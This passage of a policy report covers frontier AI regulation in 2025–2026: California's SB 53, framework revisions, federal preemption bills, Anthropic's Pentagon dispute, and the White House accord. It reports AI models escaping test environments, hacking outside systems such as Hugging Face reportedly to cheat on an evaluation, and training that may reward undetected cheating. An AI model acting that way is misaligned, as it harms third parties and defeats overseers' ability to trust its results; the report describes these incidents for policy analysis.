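Under a strict standard, 64% of the changes were silent, meaning that the account did not identify what had changed and in which direction. Under a lenient standard, which accepts any mention of the general subject, 30% were silent. For the 34% that were silent only under the strict standard, a reader would have learned that something about a subject such as outside testing had changed, but not what. Three-quarters of all the changes weakened or removed a commitment. Under the strict standard, 70% of these were silent, compared with 52% of the changes that strengthened a commitment.

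The coding is the weakest part of the study. An Anthropic Claude model did the first pass, and Zhu individually reviewed 244 of the 710 results. Repeat runs agreed closely, but they used the same model and could repeat its mistakes. No second person coded the changes independently. Zhu's review mostly moved changes out of the "silent" category, which is some evidence that Zhu wasn't looking for a dramatic result. The figures also count small and large changes equally, and many of the revisions came before SB 53 took effect, so the study doesn't show that the law led companies to weaken their promises.

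SB 53 leaves a gap by requiring a company to justify a material change but not to list what it changed. Anthropic's compliance framework has a changelog covering four versions between December 2025 and July 2026, but the company has withdrawn the three earlier texts from its website, so readers can't check the changelog against them. For its voluntary policy, by contrast, Anthropic publishes marked-up copies that show every edit. Zhu recommends requiring an itemised list of changes, which would take a company very little work.

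### How the frameworks score

Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI made the most detailed assessment of the frameworks, using 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Of the twelve companies, Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%.

The "peer ceiling", the score of an imaginary company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion, was 54%.

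| Part of risk management | Median | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Finding risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Reducing risks | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 75% |

The gap is largest in governance, which includes assigning responsibility for risk and auditing the work. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit, and the median score for having a dedicated risk executive was also zero. These practices are common in other industries and require no scientific breakthrough.

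A company could reasonably object to the benchmark because aviation and nuclear power had decades to develop their methods, and because the criteria follow an ideal that SaferAI's own researchers helped to write. The study also scores what companies put in writing, which may differ from what they do. The peer ceiling partly addresses the concern that the standards are unrealistic, because it counts only practices that some developer has already promised. It doesn't prove that one company could adopt them all at once, but it makes a median of 18% hard to defend as the best the industry can do.

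The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter control of AI, reached a similar ranking by a different method. Its *AI Safety Index*, published in December 2025, gave Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C+ each for their safety frameworks. Meta and xAI received a D+, Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) a D-, and DeepSeek and Alibaba an F.

### The first alleged breach

In February 2026, about six weeks after SB 53 took effect, a watchdog group called the Midas Project accused OpenAI of violating it. The dispute concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI had rated "High" for cybersecurity risk. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) describes both sides' positions.

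The Midas Project read the Preparedness Framework as requiring extra safeguards for any model with that rating, to catch it if it deceives people, sabotages safety research or hides its abilities. The group alleged that OpenAI had released the model without them. OpenAI replied that a model needs the safeguards only if it also has "long-range autonomy", the ability to work alone for long periods, and that this one lacked it. It conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous and pointed to a clarification in the report it published with the model. It also said it had no definitive test for long-range autonomy and relied on substitutes.

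Nathan Calvin of Encode, which had sponsored SB 53, didn't find the wording ambiguous. The Midas Project argued that even if it was, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release. That seems right, because a framework can't do much to constrain a release if the company can settle its meaning in the same report that announces the new model.

But enforcing a framework too eagerly also carries a risk. OpenAI wrote that it had no definitive evidence that the model reached the "High" threshold and had applied the rating as a precaution. If a cautious rating exposes a company to a fine, it has a reason to be less cautious next time.

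The Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and no public ruling on the allegation followed. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, called the possible violation especially embarrassing "given how low the floor SB 53 sets is".

### The Hugging Face hack

A much more serious event exposed a different weakness in July 2026, when two OpenAI models escaped from a test environment, reached the open internet and hacked Hugging Face, which hosts open-source AI models. They were reportedly looking for information that would help them cheat on an internal evaluation (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar breakouts within days.

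SB 53 was supposed to bring this kind of event to the state's attention. But Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that California officials concluded the hack did not meet the law's reporting threshold. Most of the law's categories require a different kind of harm than the theft of a company's data, and the state evidently didn't think the category for deceptive models applied. The public learned of the hack because OpenAI chose to disclose it. Senator Wiener argued that Newsom should have signed the stricter SB 1047.

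An incident that a company needn't report can still involve a breach of its framework. Fortune (2026) reported that some experts questioned whether OpenAI had properly put in place its own safeguards for models in large-scale internal use. California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation in August and served OpenAI with a subpoena in late September, according to his office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). The Alabama Attorney General's Office (2026) had announced its own subpoena on 24 August, after joining other states in a letter to the company. Alabama has no frontier AI law, so a state can evidently investigate without one.

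By early December 2026, no fine or lawsuit under SB 53 had become public. The New York and Illinois laws weren't yet in force. The public also couldn't tell how many incidents companies had reported to California, because the state's first summary wasn't due until 2027. A year is also a short time to investigate and bring a case, so the absence of penalties is poor evidence that companies complied.

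#### OpenAI asks for a stronger law

On 21 August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had once lobbied against. It wanted developers to monitor models for serious incidents during training and evaluation, and to improve security throughout development. In *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, Constantin (2026) notes that the company defined these incidents narrowly, as conduct that could get past another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information. This definition comes close to describing what had happened to Hugging Face.

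The proposal would fill a gap, but it would also require OpenAI's competitors to take precautions that OpenAI was already paying for. Darren Kimura, the head of an AI control company, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the costs could create a "moat" around established developers, but added that the protections might still be necessary. OpenAI had warned Newsom a year earlier that young companies often can't absorb the costs of compliance. SB 53's revenue test would spare the smallest companies most of these costs unless legislators widened the law.

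### Choices still open in California

Scott Singer, who helped write California's expert report, led a follow-up on how to put its "trust but verify" approach into practice. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) identifies three choices California still has to make: which companies to cover, how detailed their frameworks should be, and how officials should sort the incident reports they receive. Several contributors have since moved to AI companies or to the state office that receives those reports.

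If a framework is vague, neither the Attorney General nor an Illinois auditor has much to enforce. But if the state demands too much detail, it may lock in methods that soon go out of date, and companies may promise only what they are certain to deliver. Singer and colleagues defend SB 53 as a way to gather evidence for later laws. They also want the state to make sure it hears about enough serious incidents, and the Hugging Face case makes that need hard to dispute.

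Better reports would not settle what officials should do with them. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) argues that a government needs the legal authority to respond quickly when it learns of an imminent catastrophe, and that SB 53 provides none. The paper was about a possible federal law, but a state official who received an alarming report would have the same problem.

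In December 2026, California lawmakers proposed placing independent safety auditors inside the companies that build the most advanced models, according to PYMNTS's *California Bill Would Put Safety Auditors Inside AI Labs* (2026). An auditor who worked there all year could notice problems that a yearly visit would miss, but might also come to share the company's point of view. Fifteen months earlier, legislators had removed a much milder audit requirement from SB 53.

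## How the 2025 change in US policy divided the coalition

States became the main American lawmakers on frontier AI partly because the federal government had given up that role. President Biden issued an executive order on AI on 30 October 2023, and developers, safety researchers and federal officials all liked parts of it. President Trump rescinded it on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. By the middle of 2026, one developer was in court against the Pentagon, and people from rival AI companies were funding opposing sides in a congressional primary.

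### What each party gained from the 2023 order

Biden's order relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that gives the president powers over private industry. Companies that trained models above the computing threshold had to tell the Commerce Department about their training runs, how they protected the model weights and the results of their red-team tests. The order gave officials, who had been learning about new models from company announcements, a legal right to some of this information.

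Developers benefited because the order created no licences, no new liability and no general power to stop a release. It also gave them a federal process to cite when a state proposed stricter rules, as OpenAI did when it opposed SB 1047.

Safety researchers got a government that took catastrophic risk seriously, a threshold some of them had proposed, and a federal institute that hired some of them. For civil rights groups, the order instructed agencies to address discrimination in areas such as housing and hiring. All of them could support the order because it required so little of anyone. But Congress had never voted for it, so a later president could revoke it.

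### From safety to security

Three days after rescinding the order, Trump issued another, directing officials to review what agencies had done under the old one and to write an action plan for keeping America's lead in AI.

The new policy became clear abroad at the Paris summit in February 2025, the third in the series that began at Bletchley. Vice President JD Vance said he was "not here this morning to talk about AI safety" but about opportunity. He also said that when a large, established company asks for safety regulation, officials should ask whether the rule would help the public or the company. Critics of industry had made much the same point about regulatory capture, though most of them wanted tougher rules. The US and the UK declined to sign the summit's declaration on inclusive and sustainable AI. Anthropic's Dario Amodei called the summit a "missed opportunity".

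Days later, the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and announced that it would not work on bias or freedom of speech. The US institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said that people had used regulation and censorship "under the guise of national security" and that such standards would no longer limit innovators. But he made CAISI the industry's main contact in government for testing.

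The new names changed the institutes' politics more than their technical work, and both continued to test models for dangerous capabilities. The word "security" suited defence officials and a Republican administration that associated "safety" with policing speech. Britain's decision to leave out bias completed a change that had begun before Trump's election, since the Seoul commitments of May 2024 had already dropped the subject.

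The White House published *America's AI Action Plan* on 23 July 2025. It called for CAISI to evaluate frontier models for national security risks and for more research on understanding and controlling AI systems, both of which safety researchers wanted. It also told agencies to consider a state's AI rules when awarding AI-related funding, because the administration wanted to discourage state AI laws.

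### Two failed bans and an executive order

House Republicans put a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws into a budget bill, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 on 1 July 2025 to remove it (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026).

Republican leaders tried again in November to block state AI laws, this time through the annual defence bill. *November 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Tolentino and Lennett, 2025) describes a divided party. Senator Ted Cruz wanted a single national standard to help the US compete with China, while Senator Josh Hawley and Governor Ron DeSantis of Florida rejected the idea, and critics called it a favour to Big Tech. The second attempt also failed. *Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill* quotes John Thune, the Senate majority leader, saying that "both sides are kind of dug in".

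Trump then acted alone, issuing an order on 11 December 2025 that set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and barred states with "onerous" AI laws from some federal broadband money. A president can't cancel a state law by order, so this one had to work through lawsuits and funding. An earlier draft had relied on the constitutional limits on states' power over interstate commerce, and Lau and colleagues report that legal experts thought it went beyond the president's authority.

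Two agencies were slow to carry out the order. By the beginning of April 2026, they had not released the expected documents on state AI laws, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026). New York and Illinois both went ahead with their frontier AI laws despite the order.

### How the developers divided

People in the industry disagreed about who should make the rules and how much Congress should require of developers before overriding state laws, but few argued openly for having no rules.

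Amodei argued in The New York Times in June 2025 that the ten-year moratorium was "far too blunt an instrument", but he accepted that a federal transparency standard, once it existed, could supersede state laws. OpenAI had asked the administration that March for protection from the growing number of state bills, in return for voluntary cooperation with the federal government. By June 2026 it wanted Congress to copy the three state laws before preempting them. The stated positions of Anthropic and OpenAI had become fairly similar.

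Anthropic and OpenAI still behaved very differently in the states. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Anthropic backed successively stronger bills in New York, Illinois and Massachusetts, and was the first major developer to endorse the Illinois law. OpenAI tried to persuade states to settle on a common baseline, an approach it called "reverse federalism". If Congress eventually copies the states, Anthropic's approach raises the standard it will copy, while OpenAI's tends to keep that standard at its current level.

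Trade groups made a broader case for preemption. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) estimated that preempting state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035. Broadband Breakfast points out that about $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption. Roughly 94% of the saving therefore depends on CCIA's assumption that state laws are holding adoption back. CCIA also counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025 and 131 enacted. These counts are stronger evidence of a patchwork of state laws, but only a few of the enacted laws concern frontier models.

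#### The political money

The disagreement turned into a campaign fight over Alex Bores, the New York assemblyman and lead sponsor of the RAISE Act. Bores ran for Congress in a Manhattan district, and the political action committee Leading the Future made him its first announced target. *A New York House primary has become an AI industry family feud* (Brown, Izaguirre and Riccardi, 2026) gives the spending up to 17 June 2026, six days before the Democratic primary.

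| Group | Backers | Money | Aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, Palantir co-founder Joe Lonsdale and others | Over $100 million raised by November 2025; $7.6 million spent against Bores | Candidates friendly to the industry; rules made by Congress |
| Build American AI | Affiliated with Leading the Future | $10 million advertising campaign | A federal law that preempts state laws |
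| American Technology Excellence Project | Meta | "Tens of millions" pledged | Friendly candidates in state elections |
| Two committees led by former members of Congress | Launched by Brad Carson, a Democrat, and Chris Stewart, a Republican | $50 million fundraising goal | Candidates who support AI safeguards |
| Groups supporting Bores | Partly funded by Anthropic | More than $10 million | Bores's election |

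Chris Larsen, a cryptocurrency billionaire who had invested in Anthropic, pledged another $3.5 million for Bores.

Brockman donated as an individual, so the table doesn't show that OpenAI itself paid for the attacks. But voters could understandably miss the difference, since OpenAI's president was funding a campaign against the sponsor of a law that would regulate the company. Leading the Future says it supports AI regulation as long as Congress takes the lead.

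Bores lost to another assemblyman, Micah Lasher, according to CBS News' *Assemblyman Micah Lasher wins crowded Democratic House primary in NY-12* (2026). Bores's supporters in the industry had outspent Leading the Future, so the result hardly proves that the group's money decided the race. The loss may still deter other legislators, as Bores warned, because few candidates can count on an AI company to support them.

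The funding also makes it hard to separate a public-spirited safety community from a self-interested industry. Carson is president of Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), which campaigns for state AI laws with money from donors concerned about safety. By 2026, groups funded by a developer were backing the same kind of candidate. The other camp was not fully aligned with the administration. The White House called the launch of Leading the Future "a slap in the face" after everything Trump had done for the industry.

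### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic's worst conflict with the government was over its terms of use rather than state laws. The company wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon wanted Claude "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications" (quoted in Lau and Frame, 2026, *February 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). After months of negotiation, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology.

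The Pentagon also designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk", a label that can exclude a supplier's products from defence work. Anthropic sued, arguing that the government was punishing it for criticising the Pentagon's position in the press. It won a preliminary ruling in a federal court in California on 26 March 2026.

Two courts later reached opposite results under two different laws. In August the California court found that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the other by two votes to one. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, explains that the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. In October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the ruling still stood in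 mid-November.

The government's worry is understandable, because an army that depends on a piece of software has to know that the supplier won't change or withdraw it during an operation. But the Pentagon could have met that concern by buying from another supplier. In May it announced agreements with several large technology companies to use their AI on classified networks (Lau and Frame, 2026, *May 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*).

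OpenAI's experience suggests that the two forbidden uses were only part of the problem. In July it published principles saying it would not support mass domestic surveillance or decisions to use force without human judgement, and described them as consistent with its March agreement with the Pentagon. The principles aren't legally binding, and OpenAI may change how it applies them. The Pentagon could probably accept such limits more easily from a company that didn't insist on enforcing them.

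The appeals court's reasoning matters beyond this contract because safety frameworks also depend on a developer's ability to change, restrict or withdraw its models. The federal government asked companies to keep this control in 2023, but in 2026 it persuaded a court that such control was a danger to the state when a military supplier held it.

### The preemption bills of 2026

On 20 March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states* reports that the White House argued states should not regulate AI development because it is "an inherently interstate phenomenon" with consequences for foreign policy and national security. Under the proposal, states would keep their general laws on fraud, consumer protection and children.

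Members of Congress responded with proposals that asked for considerably more than a minimal standard.

| Proposal | What developers would face | What would happen to state laws |
|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act, draft of 4 June | Public frameworks, audits, and fines of up to $1 million a day | No state laws on model development for three years |
| FRONTIER Act, 23 July | Federal minimum requirements for frameworks, audits, incident reports and emergency orders | No "new substantive obligations" on transparency, audits or incident reporting |
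| Senate negotiators' draft, September | A duty of care, and a federal power to block unsafe models | Federal law would override them |
| Revised FRONTIER Act, summary of 19 November | Full text not yet published | Stronger state laws would survive |

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, wrote the first two drafts. Trahan's office said the first draft would "federalize" the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois, and state attorneys general could still enforce the standards. But Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) notes that the text didn't distinguish federalizing these laws from preempting them.

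Safety groups objected strongly. Carson called preemption a "generational mistake" that would turn the existing minimum into a maximum. The Institute for Law & AI called the draft the best federal attempt so far, but it also opposed passing it as written. It wanted narrower preemption and somewhat stronger federal powers.

#### What the FRONTIER Act would do

The second bill was narrower and in some respects much tougher than any state law. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require large developers to publish and follow a frontier AI framework, a duty it states in the same words as California's SB 53. But a new official in the Commerce Department would set minimum requirements for the frameworks, so companies could no longer decide entirely for themselves what to put in them.

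The largest developers, those with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI spending over three years, would also need an assessment by a licensed organisation that had proved it was independent of the industry. The assessor would judge whether the developer had reduced catastrophic risk enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh the remaining risk. A company would have to report the theft of model weights or the loss of control over a model even if no one was hurt, which SB 53 does not require.

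The bill would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model's development, release or internal use in an emergency for up to 45 days, and then for renewable periods of 90 days. Violators would face penalties of up to $10 million a day, and deliberate violations could lead to prison. No federal official, including the president, could restrict a model on the grounds of imminent catastrophic risk in any other way. The sponsors introduced the bill weeks after the Commerce Department had imposed and then lifted export controls on two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. A published procedure with written reasons and judicial review would protect companies from improvised government action, in addition to protecting the public.

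The preemption clause was harder to interpret. It barred states from adopting or enforcing laws that impose "new substantive obligations", but didn't define "new". California could have argued that SB 53's duties were not new because the law was already in force, and a developer could have argued the opposite. Overriding the states would also have made it harder to cover smaller models if they became dangerous. The Commerce Department could raise the bill's computing and spending thresholds by regulation but not lower them, and states would be unable to extend the duties to those models' developers, so Congress would have to pass another law. ARI gave its verdict on the bill in the title of *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* (2026).

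#### From a ceiling to a floor

In the Senate, Republican leaders Thune and Cruz were negotiating a bill with Amy Klobuchar, a senior Democrat. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, relays a Reuters report that the bill would require developers to design products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. Such a duty of care had been among the most disputed parts of SB 1047, which Newsom had vetoed two years earlier. The Senate bill would also let the government block a release, subject to challenge in federal court. The senators still disagreed about who should run the safety tests.

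The November elections then changed the bargaining. Democrats will hold both chambers from January 2027, according to *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (2026). On 19 November Trahan released a summary of a revised FRONTIER Act with "floor preemption", under which federal law would set a minimum and more protective state laws would remain in force. Companies that wanted a single set of rules would lose most of what they had sought.

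As of early December, Congress had passed none of these bills, and sponsors will have to reintroduce any that don't pass before the session ends in January. Preemption had failed in both the budget bill and the defence bill, and the House bill that came closest to preemption no longer included it in full.

### Which links broke

The clearest break was a legal one in January 2025, when the US government stopped requiring developers to report training runs and test results. No federal law has replaced that requirement. A further executive order in June 2026 brought back federal reviews of new frontier models, but they are voluntary.

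Technical cooperation continued and in some ways deepened. At the Trump administration's request, OpenAI delayed the general release of GPT-5.6 for about two weeks while CAISI ran extra tests and only government-approved partners had access. A White House official said that "no such permission is required or granted", but the Biden administration had never publicly obtained such a delay under its order. CAISI's director also joined the talks about restoring access to Anthropic's models in June, while the Pentagon was still treating the company as a security risk. The federal government did not act as a single party in these disputes, and its testers stayed on better terms with developers than its politicians did.

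Cooperation also continued outside Washington. Anthropic and safety groups found state legislators willing to work with them. Several leading American developers signed the EU's code after Trump returned to office, and they remain subject to the AI Act whatever Congress does. Researchers at different companies also kept their ties with one another. In July 2026, more than 1,100 people from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI signed a petition asking the US government to support international work on ways to slow automated AI development if it became too dangerous.

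"Breakdown" overstates what happened between developers and safety researchers, and "coalition" probably overstates how united they were before. In 2023 they agreed that somebody should test frontier models for a short list of extreme dangers, and most still think so. But they never agreed on binding law, and most developers disliked SB 1047 even while Biden's order was in force. The order let the two sides put off arguing about binding law until the fight over preemption forced them to.

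The civil rights groups lost much more. Their part of the 2023 order disappeared, the British institute excluded bias from its work, and none of the 2026 bills on frontier models was mainly about discrimination. In July the Federal Trade Commission warned in a proposed policy statement that a company could be breaking federal law against deceptive practices if it designs its chatbot to avoid discriminatory outputs. The commission also suggested that complying with Colorado's law against AI discrimination might expose a company to that risk.

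## The 2026 White House accord and developers' proposals for new limits

Congress had passed no frontier AI law by September 2026, and President Trump sought promises from the companies instead. On 29 September the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on how to check their most advanced models. Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for Nvidia. Two months later OpenAI's leaders proposed a much more ambitious rule, an agreed limit on how capable any company's models may become.

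The accord's name is confusing because the Trump administration uses "superintelligence" for all AI, while the word usually means a system far more capable than any human. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) describes an order, signed the same day, that replaces "artificial intelligence" with "superintelligence".

### The four layers

The accord is one page long, plus a page of signatures. Trump published it on his social network, Truth Social, and the American Presidency Project at the University of California, Santa Barbara, keeps a copy. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers.

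The first is a set of internal controls. During training and after release, companies should monitor what a model can do and whether it pursues the aims its developers intend. They should watch for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and make sure that models don't hack or enter technical systems in unintended ways. This last recommendation came after Anthropic reported four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from test environments and entered other organisations' systems without permission, and after OpenAI and Meta disclosed testing incidents of their own.

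In the second layer, a team inside the company checks that the controls work and that somebody fixes the problems they reveal. An independent outside auditor or evaluator then assesses the controls. Finally, an independent committee of the board receives reports from all these people and makes sure the company acts on them.

The accord is more specific than the 2023 White House pledges about who inside a company is accountable for safety. But none of its layers sets a capability threshold or conditions for halting. A company that found a dangerous ability would have to address it, but could apparently continue training in the meantime.

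The companies also promised to meet regularly to agree on standards and best practices. If a practice becomes an industry consensus at these voluntary meetings, California's SB 53 may require large developers to explain how they follow it.

### Deadlines and enforcement

The accord gave no dates. On 3 December the companies met the administration's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, and settled on deadlines. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists them.

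| What each company committed to | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Set up an in-house team to watch over model safety | End of December 2026 |
| Engage an outside auditor | End of December 2026 |
| Announce a plan, with dates, for technical safety controls | End of December 2026 |
| Adopt minimum standards of its own for those controls | End of January 2027 |
| Try to convene independent board members to check that it is keeping to the accord | End of January 2027 |

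Companies must hire auditors a month before they need to have any minimum standards for the auditors to check, which is an awkward order. The companies set no date for finishing an audit. The auditors' reports go to the board committee, and Mascellino mentions no duty to publish them. The commitment on board meetings is the weakest, because companies only "will aim" to hold one, according to the White House text quoted by The Jerusalem Post.

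The accord has no penalties and created no new legal duties, though Trump called it "morally binding". *Trump, Johnson preview a new AI self-policing pact* (Gold and Talcott, 2026) reports that House Speaker Mike Johnson referred to "consequences" for companies that fall short. A company that lied in public about its auditor might still break the federal law against deceptive practices. The Federal Trade Commission enforces that law, and its chairman helps lead the task force, according to *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026). But the commission would be punishing the false statement, so a company could still use a very weak audit if it described the audit truthfully.

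### Where the design came from

The accord most closely resembles ordinary corporate auditing. Managers usually run a company's controls, internal auditors test them and the board oversees the whole system, according to Governance Authority's *Internal Control*, a glossary entry for compliance staff. According to Governance Authority's *Internal Audit Independence*, internal auditors commonly report to the board or its audit committee, and the external auditor stays independent of the company.

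| Layer of the accord | Ordinary corporate practice | Frontier safety frameworks |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Managers design and run them | Tests and safeguards for severe risks |
| Internal checking team | Internal audit | Seven of twelve companies scored zero on internal audit |
| Outside auditor or evaluator | External auditor | Outside review in limited cases, as at Anthropic |
| Board committee | Audit committee | Anthropic's scaling officer reported to the board |

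The accord's list of dangers probably came from the frameworks, which had covered cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons since 2023. So the accord applies a structure from accounting to dangers the safety community had identified.

The accord's outside audit may have come from Illinois, whose governor signed an audit requirement into law twelve weeks earlier. But SB 1047 and the federal bills had also included audits, so the idea could also have come from them. The Illinois audits start in 2028, so large developers that follow the accord will mostly be starting early on something they would soon have had to do anyway.

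Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the task force and may also be a link between the accord and financial regulation. From 2017 to 2020 he ran the Securities and Exchange Commission, which oversees financial reporting by US companies. But Trump announced the task force on 4 October, five days after the signing, so Clayton's role there doesn't show that he helped design the accord.

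If the accord does borrow from corporate auditing, it omits an important part. Auditors of US public companies follow standards from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Congress created in 2002 after a series of accounting scandals. The accord has no equivalent. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that it doesn't define who may carry out an assessment, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. A firm could help design a company's controls and then approve them. It could also agree to leave major risks out of its review, and customers might mistake the narrow result for a general endorsement. Desai's company sells AI assurance and could profit from stricter qualifications, but the accord does lack these definitions.

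The Standards Authority for Frontier AI that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were reportedly planning might fill the gap, but it would let three of the audited companies decide who may audit them.

Corporate controls also have a modest aim, which Governance Authority describes as "reasonable, rather than absolute, assurance". This is sensible for financial accounts, which a company can correct the following year, but less reassuring for a model that might help somebody make a biological weapon.

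### Who took part

Gold and Talcott report that more than a dozen chief executives from AI and technology companies attended the White House meeting, but only six companies signed the accord. Microsoft and Amazon, which had made the 2023 pledges, did not sign.

In their accounts of the signing, Mascellino and Basu name executives and politicians but no evaluator or safety researcher from outside the companies. Neither explains who drafted the text. METR or the government's own testers at CAISI may have given private advice, but the public record doesn't show whether they did. The officials Stan names at the December meeting came from the task force and the White House science office, and CAISI's director is not among them.

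The public also had no chance to comment. Earlier in September, advocates had urged Trump, in a letter released by ARI (2026), to publish the government's voluntary framework for reviewing new models. The White House did publish the accord on the day of the signing, but by then the companies had already agreed to the text.

### The administration's case and its critics

At the event, the vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them, according to Robles's *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (2026). The task force is also meant to prevent overregulation, and it reportedly has 120 days to describe AI's risks and opportunities, according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House AI Task Force Will Prevent 'Overregulation'* (2026). If that period began when Trump announced the task force, its report is due around 1 February 2027,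 a day after the companies' last deadline.

The administration can fairly point out that the accord quickly got six rivals that disagree about safety to accept the same checks, while Congress was still negotiating. The accord also acknowledges that turning the measures into law may eventually make sense. To Basu, Trump presented the accord as proof that a divided industry could govern itself, and his adviser David Sacks wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility".

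Basu himself describes the accord less favourably, as Washington's formal adoption of self-regulation after the most alarming series of AI safety failures so far. *Media Monitor* (2026) summarises a Newsweek commentary that mocks the idea of relying on morality in corporate boardrooms. The commentary is a good reply to Trump's phrase, but it doesn't address the four layers.

On the day of the signing, The New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Such a case is a better test of the accord. The accord might help, because the people who check the controls report to a board committee, and executives would find it harder to keep a warning to themselves. But the committee would still have to overrule the executives, possibly at great cost to the company, and nobody outside would know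 if it chose not to. Companies have also broken easier promises, such as the Seoul commitment to publish a safety framework.

### A limit measured in perplexity

On 30 November 2026 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and Greg Brockman, who had signed the accord, proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits would change over time, and a developer would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) reports that the two would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity as the measure.

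Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. For each token in a passage, the model assigns probabilities to all the tokens that might come next. The measure uses only the probability p that the model gave to the token that did come next:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N))

N is the number of tokens. Suppose a passage has four tokens and a model gave them probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25. The average negative logarithm of these probabilities, called the loss, is about 1.04, so the perplexity is exp(1.04), or about 2.83. The model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing among 2.83 equally likely tokens each time. A model that gave every token a probability of 0.5 would have a perplexity of 2, and a perfect predictor would have a perplexity of 1. Because lower perplexity is better, an upper limit on a model's ability would be written as a minimum perplexity.

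A week earlier, OpenAI had published a record in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) of how well its models predicted its own code. METR used those figures in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026) to calculate that the loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. If that pace continues, models could reach a limit set on this scale much sooner than the older trend suggests.

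Perplexity has one clear advantage over the computing thresholds in existing laws. It measures how well a model predicts text, so it would reflect improvements in method that a count of training operations misses.

#### Anthropic's reply

Jared Kaplan, an Anthropic co-founder who helped establish the scaling laws for language models, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate. But he argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to game and would push developers towards more reinforcement learning.

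The first objection resembles the one against computing thresholds. Perplexity measures a base model at the end of pretraining, so two products built on the same base model could have the same score even if further training gave them very different abilities.

A developer could game the measure by using longer tokens. In the example, the model gave the whole passage a probability of 0.5 × 0.25 × 0.5 × 0.25, or 1/64. Suppose another developer's model splits the passage into two longer tokens and gives it the same probability. The two models predict the text equally well, but the second has a perplexity of √64, or 8, and looks far from the limit. Developers could prevent this by measuring the loss per character. They would also have to agree on which text to use. Private code is useful because a model is unlikely to have memorised it, but outsiders can't repeat the test without it.

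The objection about reinforcement learning is the most serious because it would apply even if everybody reported honestly. A developer that had reached the limit in pretraining could still improve its product through reinforcement learning, which can reward cheating that nobody notices. So a rule meant to slow dangerous progress could favour a kind of training that is harder to supervise. This argument doesn't depend on Anthropic's motives, though as a competitor Anthropic has some reason to find fault with OpenAI's yardstick.

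Perplexity also doesn't show where human ability lies, so somebody would have to decide which score counts as too far beyond it by judging how much risk is acceptable.

### The pattern of 2023 with different authors

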